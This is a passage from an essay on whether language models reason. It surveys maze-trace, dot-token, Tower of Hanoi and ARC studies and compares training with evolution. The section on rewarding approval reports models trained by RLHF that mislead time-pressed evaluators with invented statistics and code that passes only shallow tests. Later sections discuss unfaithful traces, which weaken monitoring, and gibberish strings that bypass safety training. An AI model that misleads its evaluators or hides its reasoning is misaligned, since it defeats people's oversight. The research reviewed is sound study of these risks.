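Accuracy was lower when only some of the traces in the training set were swapped than when all or none were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. But consistency alone is not enough, because the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues shuffled all the steps in every trace. Unlike a shuffled trace, a swapped trace is still an orderly search of some maze. In both experiments, models performed well after training on traces that had the right organisation but the wrong details.

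### Dots instead of words

If a trace about the wrong maze can help, a model may not need words at all. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the trace with a row of dots. In their main task, the network is given a list of digit strings and must determine whether any three sum to zero when each digit position is added separately and tens are dropped. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

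On lists of twelve three-digit items, a small network that had to answer immediately was right 66 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing on this task. A network given dots between the question and the answer was right every time. The network without dots made five times as many passes through the training data, so its lower accuracy was not due to less training. It could do the task on lists of six items, so it had no general difficulty with the question.

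The dots contain no information, but the network computes internal numbers for each dot, and these can differ from dot to dot. Twelve items make 66 pairs. The network can add a different pair at each dot simultaneously, and the next layer can check whether a third item brings any of these sums to zero. Pfau and colleagues confirmed that the numbers computed at the dots held useful results by freezing most of the network and retraining only its final layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose as they made more dots available.

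The network learned this method only when half of its training examples had written traces that broke the problem into the same independent additions. When trained only on dots, it did no better than a network that answers immediately. When the written traces used steps that depended on earlier results, eight out of nine networks failed to benefit from dots. So the networks had to copy visible reasoning before they could carry out a similar procedure without writing it down. This counts against the view that copying traces can teach only how traces look.

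Dots also have a limit that written steps do not. Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups many times. To follow the ball, you need to know where it is after one swap before you can work out the next. A network can write down each position, but if it produces only dots, it has to fit the whole chain of dependent steps within its fixed number of layers. Pfau and colleagues use results from the theory of computation to show that dots, unlike written steps, cannot remove this restriction.

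Commercial models of 2023, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests, but more recent models do. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent on a task that involves adding two facts. Kimi K2, another open model, rose from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent with 50 counting tokens in place of dots. The extra tokens did not help when they came before the question, before the model had been given anything to compute. These gains are modest, but they show that models can do some useful work that does not appear in the text they write.

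### Rewarding approval

In the experiments so far, the models learned by copying. An approval reward lets a model depart from its examples in any direction that pleases the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effect on judges who had little time. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

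In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model to score highly with a network that predicts human judgements, and repeated the experiment with a second such network. Training raised the evaluators' approval of the model's answers by 6.0 percentage points with one network and 9.4 with the other, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one network and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other.

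Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to recognize as wrong. For instance, the model would defend one option at the beginning and the other at the end. After the training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics, and an evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing.

The other task was programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tried each program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing each program's two simplest tests. After training, evaluators accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong programs, up from 29.6 per cent. In one case the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's attempt passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but its errors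 were easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the misleading behavior, which came from the difference between what is correct and what the judge accepts.

The experiment used fairly small models, of about 7 billion parameters. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the results are most informative about judges who cannot check what they approve. Mercier and Sperber argue that persuasion stayed tied to the truth in human evolution because listeners could check arguments, and these evaluators were poorly placed to do so. Human students can also exploit a hurried judge. In the Interconnects post, the writer admits to winning partial credit in coursework by reproducing some procedure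 at random and letting the grader take it for an attempt at the problem.

Traces can mislead readers even if the model was never rewarded for misleading them. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people who could not check an answer themselves saw it either alone or with the model's trace. Seeing the trace made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

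### Rewarding checked answers

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, with rewards based on checking its answers instead of a human judge's ratings. The reward did not depend on how the reasoning trace looked. During training, the traces grew longer and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek's researchers also highlighted an "aha moment", where the model seemed to interrupt itself with a sudden insight.

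DeepSeek also trained the released version, R1, on carefully chosen English traces so that people could read its reasoning. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this made the answers less accurate. If so, improving the appearance of the reasoning interfered with whatever the traces were doing.

They also dispute that longer traces are a sign of harder thinking. DeepSeek's method divides the reward for a right answer equally among the tokens of the trace, and they argue that this by itself encourages length. In the maze experiments, trace length was somewhat related to difficulty for familiar kinds of maze and unrelated for unfamiliar ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues removed the walls, so that A\* would hardly need to search, a network trained on complicated mazes solved only 5 of 100 problems and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

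Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their maze networks further with a reward for correct routes. On mazes without loops, the accuracy of the network that had learned from swapped traces rose from 83.3 to 99.5 per cent, though its traces were still all invalid. On mazes with loops, the accuracy of the network that had learned from correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its right answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The validity check is strict, since one illegal entry in thousands of tokens fails a trace, but the result still supports Izmailov's doubt that rewarding answers gives a model any incentive to write faithful traces.

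It is harder to establish whether checked rewards give a model new abilities or only make it use its existing ones more reliably. Consider a base model that solves a certain problem in 2 per cent of its attempts. In 200 attempts it has a chance of

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

of solving it at least once. Checked rewards might raise its success rate from 2 to 60 per cent. That is an enormous improvement for anyone who wants an answer, but the solution was within the model's reach all along. If the base model never solves the problem, there is no successful attempt for the reward to strengthen. (Many attempts also give a model many chances to hit on a short answer by luck, so this way of counting can flatter the base model.)

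*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current training of this kind produces no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning, and that the trained models stay within the limits of their base models. It suggests this may be because the training explores too little of the vast space of possible texts, or because the models need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new experience. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

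The two claims are compatible. A reward can strengthen only attempts that succeed, but a model that has become good at easy problems will make different attempts at harder ones, and some of these may succeed where the base model's never did. Inferring a permanent limit from one training method is therefore risky. But if the earlier finding holds for a given model, its reasoning came mostly from pretraining on human text, the stage that best fits the mimicry argument.

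### Do traces cause answers?

These experiments change what a model learns from. Researchers can also test whether a trained model depends on its trace by altering the trace as the model uses it. In a 2025 study reported by Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined leading open reasoning models on mathematics problems. They found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in the models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that the models did almost as well with half the steps removed.

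This is a large share, but it leaves between 40 and 70 per cent of the steps with more than a minimal effect. A step can also be part of the reasoning even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose you add up a bill twice and get £84 both times. If someone erased either calculation, you would still pay £84, although both were part of your reasoning. Some steps in a trace are probably checks of this sort, and others may be padding. Removing steps one at a time can't always distinguish the two.

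A trace can also leave out something that affected the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic measured how often models mention a hint they have used. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the study's finding that a reasoning model's answers are not always faithful to its traces, and think the surprised reaction to the study shows how readily people trust traces. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it is like a student who sees the answer on a neighbour's paper and then writes a derivation that arrives at it. The derivation may be sound, and the student may even have needed parts of it, but it does not fully explain why she gave that answer.

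A trace can therefore be useful without being faithful. The row of dots is an extreme example, since it helps the network but gives the reader no information. This matters for safety because some researchers want developers to keep traces readable so that people can monitor models for misconduct. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to rely on such monitoring in dangerous settings until there is better evidence that traces correspond to what happens inside the network. They would rather have someone verify the solutions.

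### Approximate retrieval or computation

Kambhampati's own hypothesis is that a reasoning model's trace adds text to its input that makes a good solution more likely to come next, and that the model pieces this solution together from examples of reasoning in its training text. He compares the trace to mumbling words to jog your memory, where it barely matters which words you use as long as they help.

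Kambhampati and colleagues express part of the idea as a formula. Let T be a task and PA some added text, which they call a prompt augmentation. The added text helps if

P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

where LLM(x) is what the model writes when given x. Training teaches a model to produce a helpful PA for each task. Nothing in the formula requires PA to make sense to people, and they point out that strings of gibberish can make chatbots ignore their safety training. They present this as a speculation worth investigating. They also allow that a trace may have a meaning people can follow, but think this may be a coincidence that arises because the training text was written by people.

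The rival view is that traces carry out part of a computation, as writing down the ball's positions would for a model that had to follow it under the cups.

Both views can explain most of what happened when researchers damaged the traces. If a trace only helps the model retrieve something from memory, false sums shouldn't matter much, and many steps should be dispensable. Someone who favours computation can reply that a model that learned from false sums may still do correct ones on real problems. The effect of shuffling the steps is easier to explain on the computational view, since a step can't use a result that comes after it. But a defender of retrieval could say that shuffled text resembles nothing in the model's memory and so retrieves nothing useful.

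Retrieval is a poor explanation of the experiments with dots, even though they are often cited in its favour. There are 10³⁶ possible lists of twelve three-digit items, and the network had trained on only 10 million examples, so it could not have been recalling answers. A row of identical dots could not have cued any particular memory either. Retrieval also explains the maze results poorly. In mazes without loops, only one route leads from start to goal, and a route copied from another maze would almost certainly hit a wall. A network that solves 83 per cent of such mazes must be computing something about the given maze, even if its trace describes a different one. These results support Kambhampati's claim that the meaning of a trace can be incidental, but they count against the idea that the networks mostly retrieve their answers, at least in small networks on artificial tasks. Large models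 are trained on trillions of words, so they have far more to retrieve.

He also argues that describing each step before giving a solution is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. That is plausible for short problems. But when a problem has more dependent steps than the network's layers can compute, guessing the solution directly is harder than writing out the steps, each of which only has to go slightly beyond the one before.

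Kambhampati and colleagues also object to inferring anything from R1's "aha". They argue that a person who says it reports a change in her state of mind, whereas the model has no such state, and all that changes from one run to the next is that its text is one token longer. This goes too far, because Claude's internal states represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line, so a model can represent something that is not yet in its text. R1's "aha" could in principle follow from such a state, or R1 could write it because people write "aha" at this point in a solution. We can't tell which from the word alone.

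The evidence that most favours Kambhampati is a network's poor performance on mazes that need longer traces than those in its training examples. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the network on mazes whose correct A\* traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2 per cent of those with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and barely half of those solutions came with a valid trace. A\* works the same way on a maze of any size. A network that had learned it might still make occasional mistakes, and would have more chances to make them in a longer trace. But if mistakes occurred at a constant rate per token, a success rate of 68 per cent at 2,250 tokens, the middle of the training range, would fall only to about 48 per cent at 4,250. The network did much worse than that, so it had probably learned something that resembles A\* on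 mazes of the size it was trained on and stops working on larger ones.

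## How reasoning models perform on unfamiliar problems

Valmeekam and colleagues made all of their network's training mazes themselves, so they could tell that it failed on unfamiliar ones. Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders don't know what text the models learned from, which makes it difficult to find a problem that is certainly new to a model.

### What counts as a new problem

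If a model's training text included a test question and its answer, the model may simply recall the answer. Researchers call this contamination. It is like a student seeing this year's exam paper in advance, which gives an unfair advantage that practising on past papers does not.

Evidence of contamination is usually indirect. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, so it was probably easier, but the models scored lower on it. One possible explanation is that the 2024 problems had been online longer and were in the models' training text.

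Researchers can prevent a model from answering from memory by writing problems after its training ends, generating them by computer, keeping them secret, or using problems that nobody has solved. But the model may still solve a new problem with a shortcut. To rule that out, researchers need problems where the shortcut and the real rule give different answers.

### Improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out where to look for such problems from how language models learn, which is by predicting each word from the words before it (autoregression). They predicted that these models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

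One task in "Embers of Autoregression" was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". To decode a message, you move every letter back by the same number of places, whether or not the message makes sense. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

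GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task. One task was to decode a sentence in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

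Bayes' rule suggests how such errors could arise. If m is a possible message and c is the coded text, then

P(m | c) ∝ P(c | m) P(m)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For someone who decodes every letter exactly, P(c | m) is 1 for the right message and 0 for all others, so it makes no difference how common the message is. For a decoder that is unsure of some letters, it does. Suppose the letters seem to fit the right message five times as well as a rival, but the rival is 20 times as common in English. The decoder will then favour the rival by four to one. That would be sensible if the letters were smudged, but here they were all legible.

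A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1, the first reasoning model. They report that it did much better on rare tasks. When forming acronyms, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time using the second letter of each word, against 100 per cent using the first. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. When all the words in a list began with "i", it was also worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

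Both models are obsolete, so these percentages are no guide to current models, but they do show that o1 used a mixture of methods. A system that only guessed likely sentences would almost never decode an unlikely one, so o1 must have used the letters, but not reliably enough to stop likelihood from affecting its answers.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Apple study used puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one.

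With three disks, you move the smallest to the third peg and the middle one to the second, then put the smallest on top of the middle one. This frees the largest disk, which you move to the third peg. You then move the smallest back to the first peg, the middle one onto the largest, and the smallest onto the middle one, for a total of seven moves.

The same method works for any number of disks. You move all but the largest to the second peg, move the largest to the third, and then move the others on top of it. The number of moves for n disks is therefore

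T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues asked several reasoning models for complete lists of moves, and a program checked each move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond that. Their traces grew longer as the puzzle grew, then became shorter around the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of room to write more. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

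The sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p = 0.99, the chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 73 per cent for five disks, 28 per cent for seven, 8 per cent for eight and under 1 per cent for nine. The accuracy of a person who understood the method but made an uncorrected slip once in a hundred moves would "collapse" in the same way.

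Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks before making a mistake, but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. If it were equally likely to slip on any move, its first mistake would come at about the same point on average in both puzzles. And if it had slipped once in a hundred moves on the five-disk puzzle, it would have failed about a quarter of the time, but it didn't fail that often. Claude may have seen more written solutions for some sizes than for others, or it may have had more trouble keeping track of more disks.

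*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model working without a reasoning trace, attempted the puzzle with seven disks. At move 23 it put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It continued with more moves, many of them illegal, and after move 63 wrote that every disk was on the last peg. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks, and 63 with six.

#### Replies to the Apple study

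*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argues that the models could give the method but did not write out the whole answer. One model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

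Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require. He concedes that the models failed well before that, and suggests they incorrectly estimated how much they could write. Shojaee and colleagues answer that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40, so these models wrote wrong moves and did not merely stop early. They also point out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training text. If so, a model could write one from memory, as many programming students could.

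Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model never had to write a long answer but still struggled with about eight or more disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was clearly right. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is present. The unsolvable versions had six or more pairs and a boat that held three. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

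Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but often failed with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because each actor can stay with her agent throughout. Two pairs row over and one pair rows back, again and again, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and the solver has to find an order that keeps everyone safe. Gemini could therefore follow a simple pattern for nearly 200 steps, but had more difficulty when it had to search for a solution.

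#### Has anyone repeated the test?

In 2026 Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model.

The closest study is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy beyond a certain difficulty. They interpret an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching, but their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, given above, predicts such a drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. GPT-5 Pro is also older than GPT-5.5, so their results do not contradict Bubeck.

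Kambhampati thinks Apple exposed a limit on how many steps the models' training enables them to follow, and that newer models have extended this limit unevenly. To find out whether he or Bubeck is right, researchers could give models an unfamiliar puzzle with a method as simple as the one for Apple's, and check whether the error rate per move stays the same as the puzzle grows. Showing that a new model can solve Apple's puzzle with ten disks would not be enough, because Apple's puzzles have been famous since 2025 and developers may have trained models on long solutions to them.

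### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a new problem using a rule that the problem's designers did not have in mind. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues looked for such cases using 480 puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to another grid. The researchers gave the models each grid as a table of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and asked for the rule as well as the answer.

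OpenAI's o3 got up to 77.1 per cent of the grids right, while people, who saw pictures, got 73 per cent. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and choose the second smallest. The rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the top and bottom objects had to be removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. That rule also fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong answer.

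When the models received pictures instead of numbers, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6 per cent, or to 29.2 per cent when it could write and run programs. Yet a substantial share of the models' rules for the pictures captured the intended idea. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability with numbers and understated it with pictures.

These unintended rules are not obviously failures of reasoning, since someone who infers the wrong rule from the evidence has still made an inference. A few examples always fit many rules, and a system that receives colours as numbers has access to the order of those numbers as well as their positions. But the results show that the models often fail to pick out the features that people find relevant, and a rule that depends on colour numbers may fail if someone renumbers the colours.

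We also can't be sure that the models used the rules they stated, since Claude described carrying the 1 when it hadn't. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked. That is reassuring, but two different rules can produce the same grid.

ConceptARC's puzzles had been public since 2023, so models could have seen them in training. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind and used it to make 1,600. Each puzzle has ten test grids, so a wrong rule that happens to work on one grid is less likely to work on all of them. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

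Two simple calculations help to interpret these figures. If a model had the right rule for 63.5 per cent of the puzzles and always applied it correctly, it would get all ten grids right on 63.5 per cent of them. If each grid were a separate gamble with a 63.5 per cent chance of success, it would do so on only

0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about one per cent. The models were somewhere in between. They seem to have had a dependable rule for some puzzles, and for others something that worked only on some of the grids.

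Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar states even when their rules were quite different. Puzzles about the same concept, such as inside and outside, were less likely to do so. The models therefore represent something more general than the individual puzzle, but this does not by itself show that they use it to find the answer.

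### An unsolved problem in geometry

The answer to an unsolved problem cannot be in the training text. The unit distance problem is to find how fast the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart grows as the number of points increases. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs. Rearranging them to form two equilateral triangles with one-unit sides and a shared side gives five.

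According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's model solved the problem in a single attempt. Kambhampati and Mitchell point out that many successful AI systems combine a model with ordinary software that guides it and checks its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean. Bubeck said OpenAI's model did not use Lean and that the proof came from its own chain of thought.

He also said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it, but OpenAI had released the rewritten summary instead. Mathematicians can check the proof without trusting OpenAI, but they can't tell from a summary how many approaches the model tried, or whether it found the main idea by working towards it or by trying one known technique after another. One announced success also doesn't show how often the model fails on other open problems.

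The model may have recalled the techniques it used, as mathematicians recall lemmas, but it still had to combine them so that each step followed logically.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task while doing it. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so a player has to learn by playing what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them.

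The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent when the test launched in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three scores are for games that the foundation does not publish. The March result therefore did not show a permanent limit.

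GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The difference raises the question of whether the test measures the model or the whole system. Gilestro distinguishes a bare pretrained model from a chatbot and from a larger system with tools and memory, and makes his strongest claims about intelligence only for the larger systems. We still say that a person did the reasoning when she used a notebook to solve a problem she couldn't solve in her head.

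The scores do not show how the models improved. They may have become better at exploring, or developers may have trained them on many similar games. In the second case, the kind of problem would be familiar even though the rules of each test game were new.

Earlier failures suggest what had to change. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game that depends on a mirror effect. GPT-5.5 identified the effect but did not settle on it, and then considered whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. In another game, Opus 4.7 formed a false theory about a timer and kept clicking based on it.

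### What these results mean for the three standards

By the success standard, the best systems of 2026 reason about a wide and growing range of problems, including some that were certainly new. It is less clear how reliable they are, because the newest systems have not been given some of the tests that older ones failed. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

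The process standard requires more than right answers, but performance on new problems is still evidence about the process. Success on a puzzle that a program has just generated can't come from a stored answer, so it raises the probability that the model used some more general procedure, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. If a model had learned the general method for the Tower of Hanoi and only made random slips, the point of its first mistake would not depend on the number of disks, but Claude's did. The older models therefore probably had a method that worked best for small puzzles. For the newest models, similarly detailed records of errors would be more useful than another high score.

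Correct answers are almost no evidence of whether a model meets the taking standard on Boghossian's version, which requires a thinker who is responsible for the inference. Broome's version is easier to test, because he requires a reasoner to be open to correction. In a game without instructions, a player has to form a theory, try it out and give it up if the game doesn't respond as expected. Opus 4.7 failed to do this when it kept clicking. A model that regularly gave up its theories at the right moment would behave as Broome's account leads us to expect of a reasoner.

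### Traces of training in the errors

The way the models were trained plausibly explains many of these failures. McCoy and colleagues compare them to human back pain, which may arise partly because our skeleton evolved from that of four-legged animals. Pretraining rewards likely text, and GPT-4 turned an unlikely cipher into a likely sentence. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude did worse at River Crossing than at the Tower of Hanoi because the web has fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. The successes also fit this explanation. Kambhampati notes that reasoning models have improved steadily in mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to rewards based on checked answers.

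A model's better performance on familiar problems doesn't show whether it is reasoning or only imitating, because familiarity helps with both. People also reason better about familiar things, as when they solved the card puzzle once it was about stamps and envelopes. It is more useful to ask how much of the gap remains when the model has time to work carefully. The early version of o1 tended to write longer traces for unlikely messages than for likely ones, but it still got more of the unlikely ones wrong.

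## Where natural selection and machine training differ

Explaining a model's errors by its training, as we explain back pain by our four-legged ancestors, treats training as similar to evolution. Natural selection and gradient descent do both keep changes according to their effects, and the counterexample from human evolution depends only on this similarity. But someone who argues that language models *probably* reason, because people do, must also show that training shares with evolution whatever made reasoning useful to our ancestors.

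### What the two processes reward

Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for the results of their actions. A hunter who misread the tracks went hungry, however well he could defend his reading. In pretraining, a network's predictions have no effect on the text that comes next.

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns from rewards. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models only mimic people who have a model of the world. He said the models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also argued that imitation provides no standard for the right thing to say, and that there is no knowledge without one.

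This underrates text that reports events. Whether a medical report continues with "elevated" or "normal" depends on the patient's blood, so a network that predicts the word well has predicted something about the world. But the network can't order another test. Someone with a barometer can push its needle down and see that no storm follows, but a learner that only reads will keep finding low readings and storms together unless it reads a report of that experiment.

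Sutton makes a partial exception for mathematics. He says that a system has to learn about the physical world from its consequences, whereas mathematics is more a matter of computation. He also says that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. His objection is therefore weakest for mathematical reasoning, which is the kind models have done best.

In one respect, pretraining rewards reasoning more directly than evolution did. The ability to follow a proof probably helped few of our ancestors have more children. But the training text contains many proofs, and a network that could follow them would predict them better.

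The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *The space of minds* that animals must handle many tasks, some of them posed by rivals, and can die if they fail at any of them. A language model that can't count the r's in "strawberry" is still deployed, so he thinks language models' abilities are more uneven than animals'. Natural selection tests a limited range of abilities too, since zebras, for example, never needed arithmetic. Karpathy also notes that companies increasingly choose between versions of a model by testing which one brings users back. This rewards approval on an enormous scale, which supports the sceptic's argument.

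### What the two processes adjust

Natural selection could change the human brain only through the genome, a string of about 3 billion chemical letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes the whole string about 750 megabytes. By a common estimate, the brain has 100 trillion connections. Recording even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 genomes, so the genome cannot specify each connection individually. Instead, it supplies rules by which a brain grows and learns. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a network directly.

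In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can learn to sound friendly without being anyone's friend, even though evolution made humans care about their friends. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive. A creature could in principle look friendly by storing a guide to what a friend would do in every situation, with notes on when betrayal is safe, but that guide wouldn't fit into a handful of genes. Genes that made people care about their friends were a much simpler way to get nearly the same behaviour. Gradient descent isn't limited to such simple solutions, because it can store huge numbers of conversational patterns in a model.

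The argument also applies to reasoning. Suppose our ancestors benefited from reaching sensible conclusions, or at least from sounding as if they had. The genome could not store a conclusion for every situation, so it had to encode a brain that could work conclusions out. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters might instead store the patterns of reasoned writing. A sceptic can therefore accept that evolution produced reasoners and still explain why training on text might not.

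Yudkowsky and Soares don't draw this conclusion themselves. They say that predicting human conversation requires some form of intelligence but doesn't require sharing the speaker's state, just as you can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

Reasoning is harder to fake than drunkenness or friendliness. A false friend behaves like a true one as long as there is no benefit in betrayal, so training may never distinguish them. But a learner that has memorised its sums will behave differently from one that can add as soon as they get a new sum and somebody checks the answer. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest when the problems are familiar or the judge is careless.

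### Whether networks have a bottleneck of their own

The difference in size between a genome and a model is smaller than it looks. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store less than five genomes' worth of information, and one with 405 billion parameters, such as the largest version of Llama 3.1, could store over 240.

A network's training text is also far too large for it to store in full. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, Karpathy calls what the network retains a "hazy recollection" of the text. A network could still store a vast number of shortcuts, though, and a larger one has room for more.

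But the bottleneck argument is about more than size, because a gene acts through the growth of the brain and can influence a great many connections at once. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* describes how researchers imitate this by evolving artificial networks from rules of development, which a program applies repeatedly to produce regular patterns of connections. One could test the argument by giving these networks and ordinary ones the same varied problems and comparing how often each kind learns a general method.

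The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary networks favour simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent has some bias towards them, though they think natural selection's bias is much sharper. Nanda and colleagues' network shifted from memorising to a general solution before it ran out of space, but only under weight decay or a similar constraint. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks sometimes shifted from a general solution to memorising. A genome is always small, whereas the pressure on a network towards simplicity depends on how its developers set up the training.

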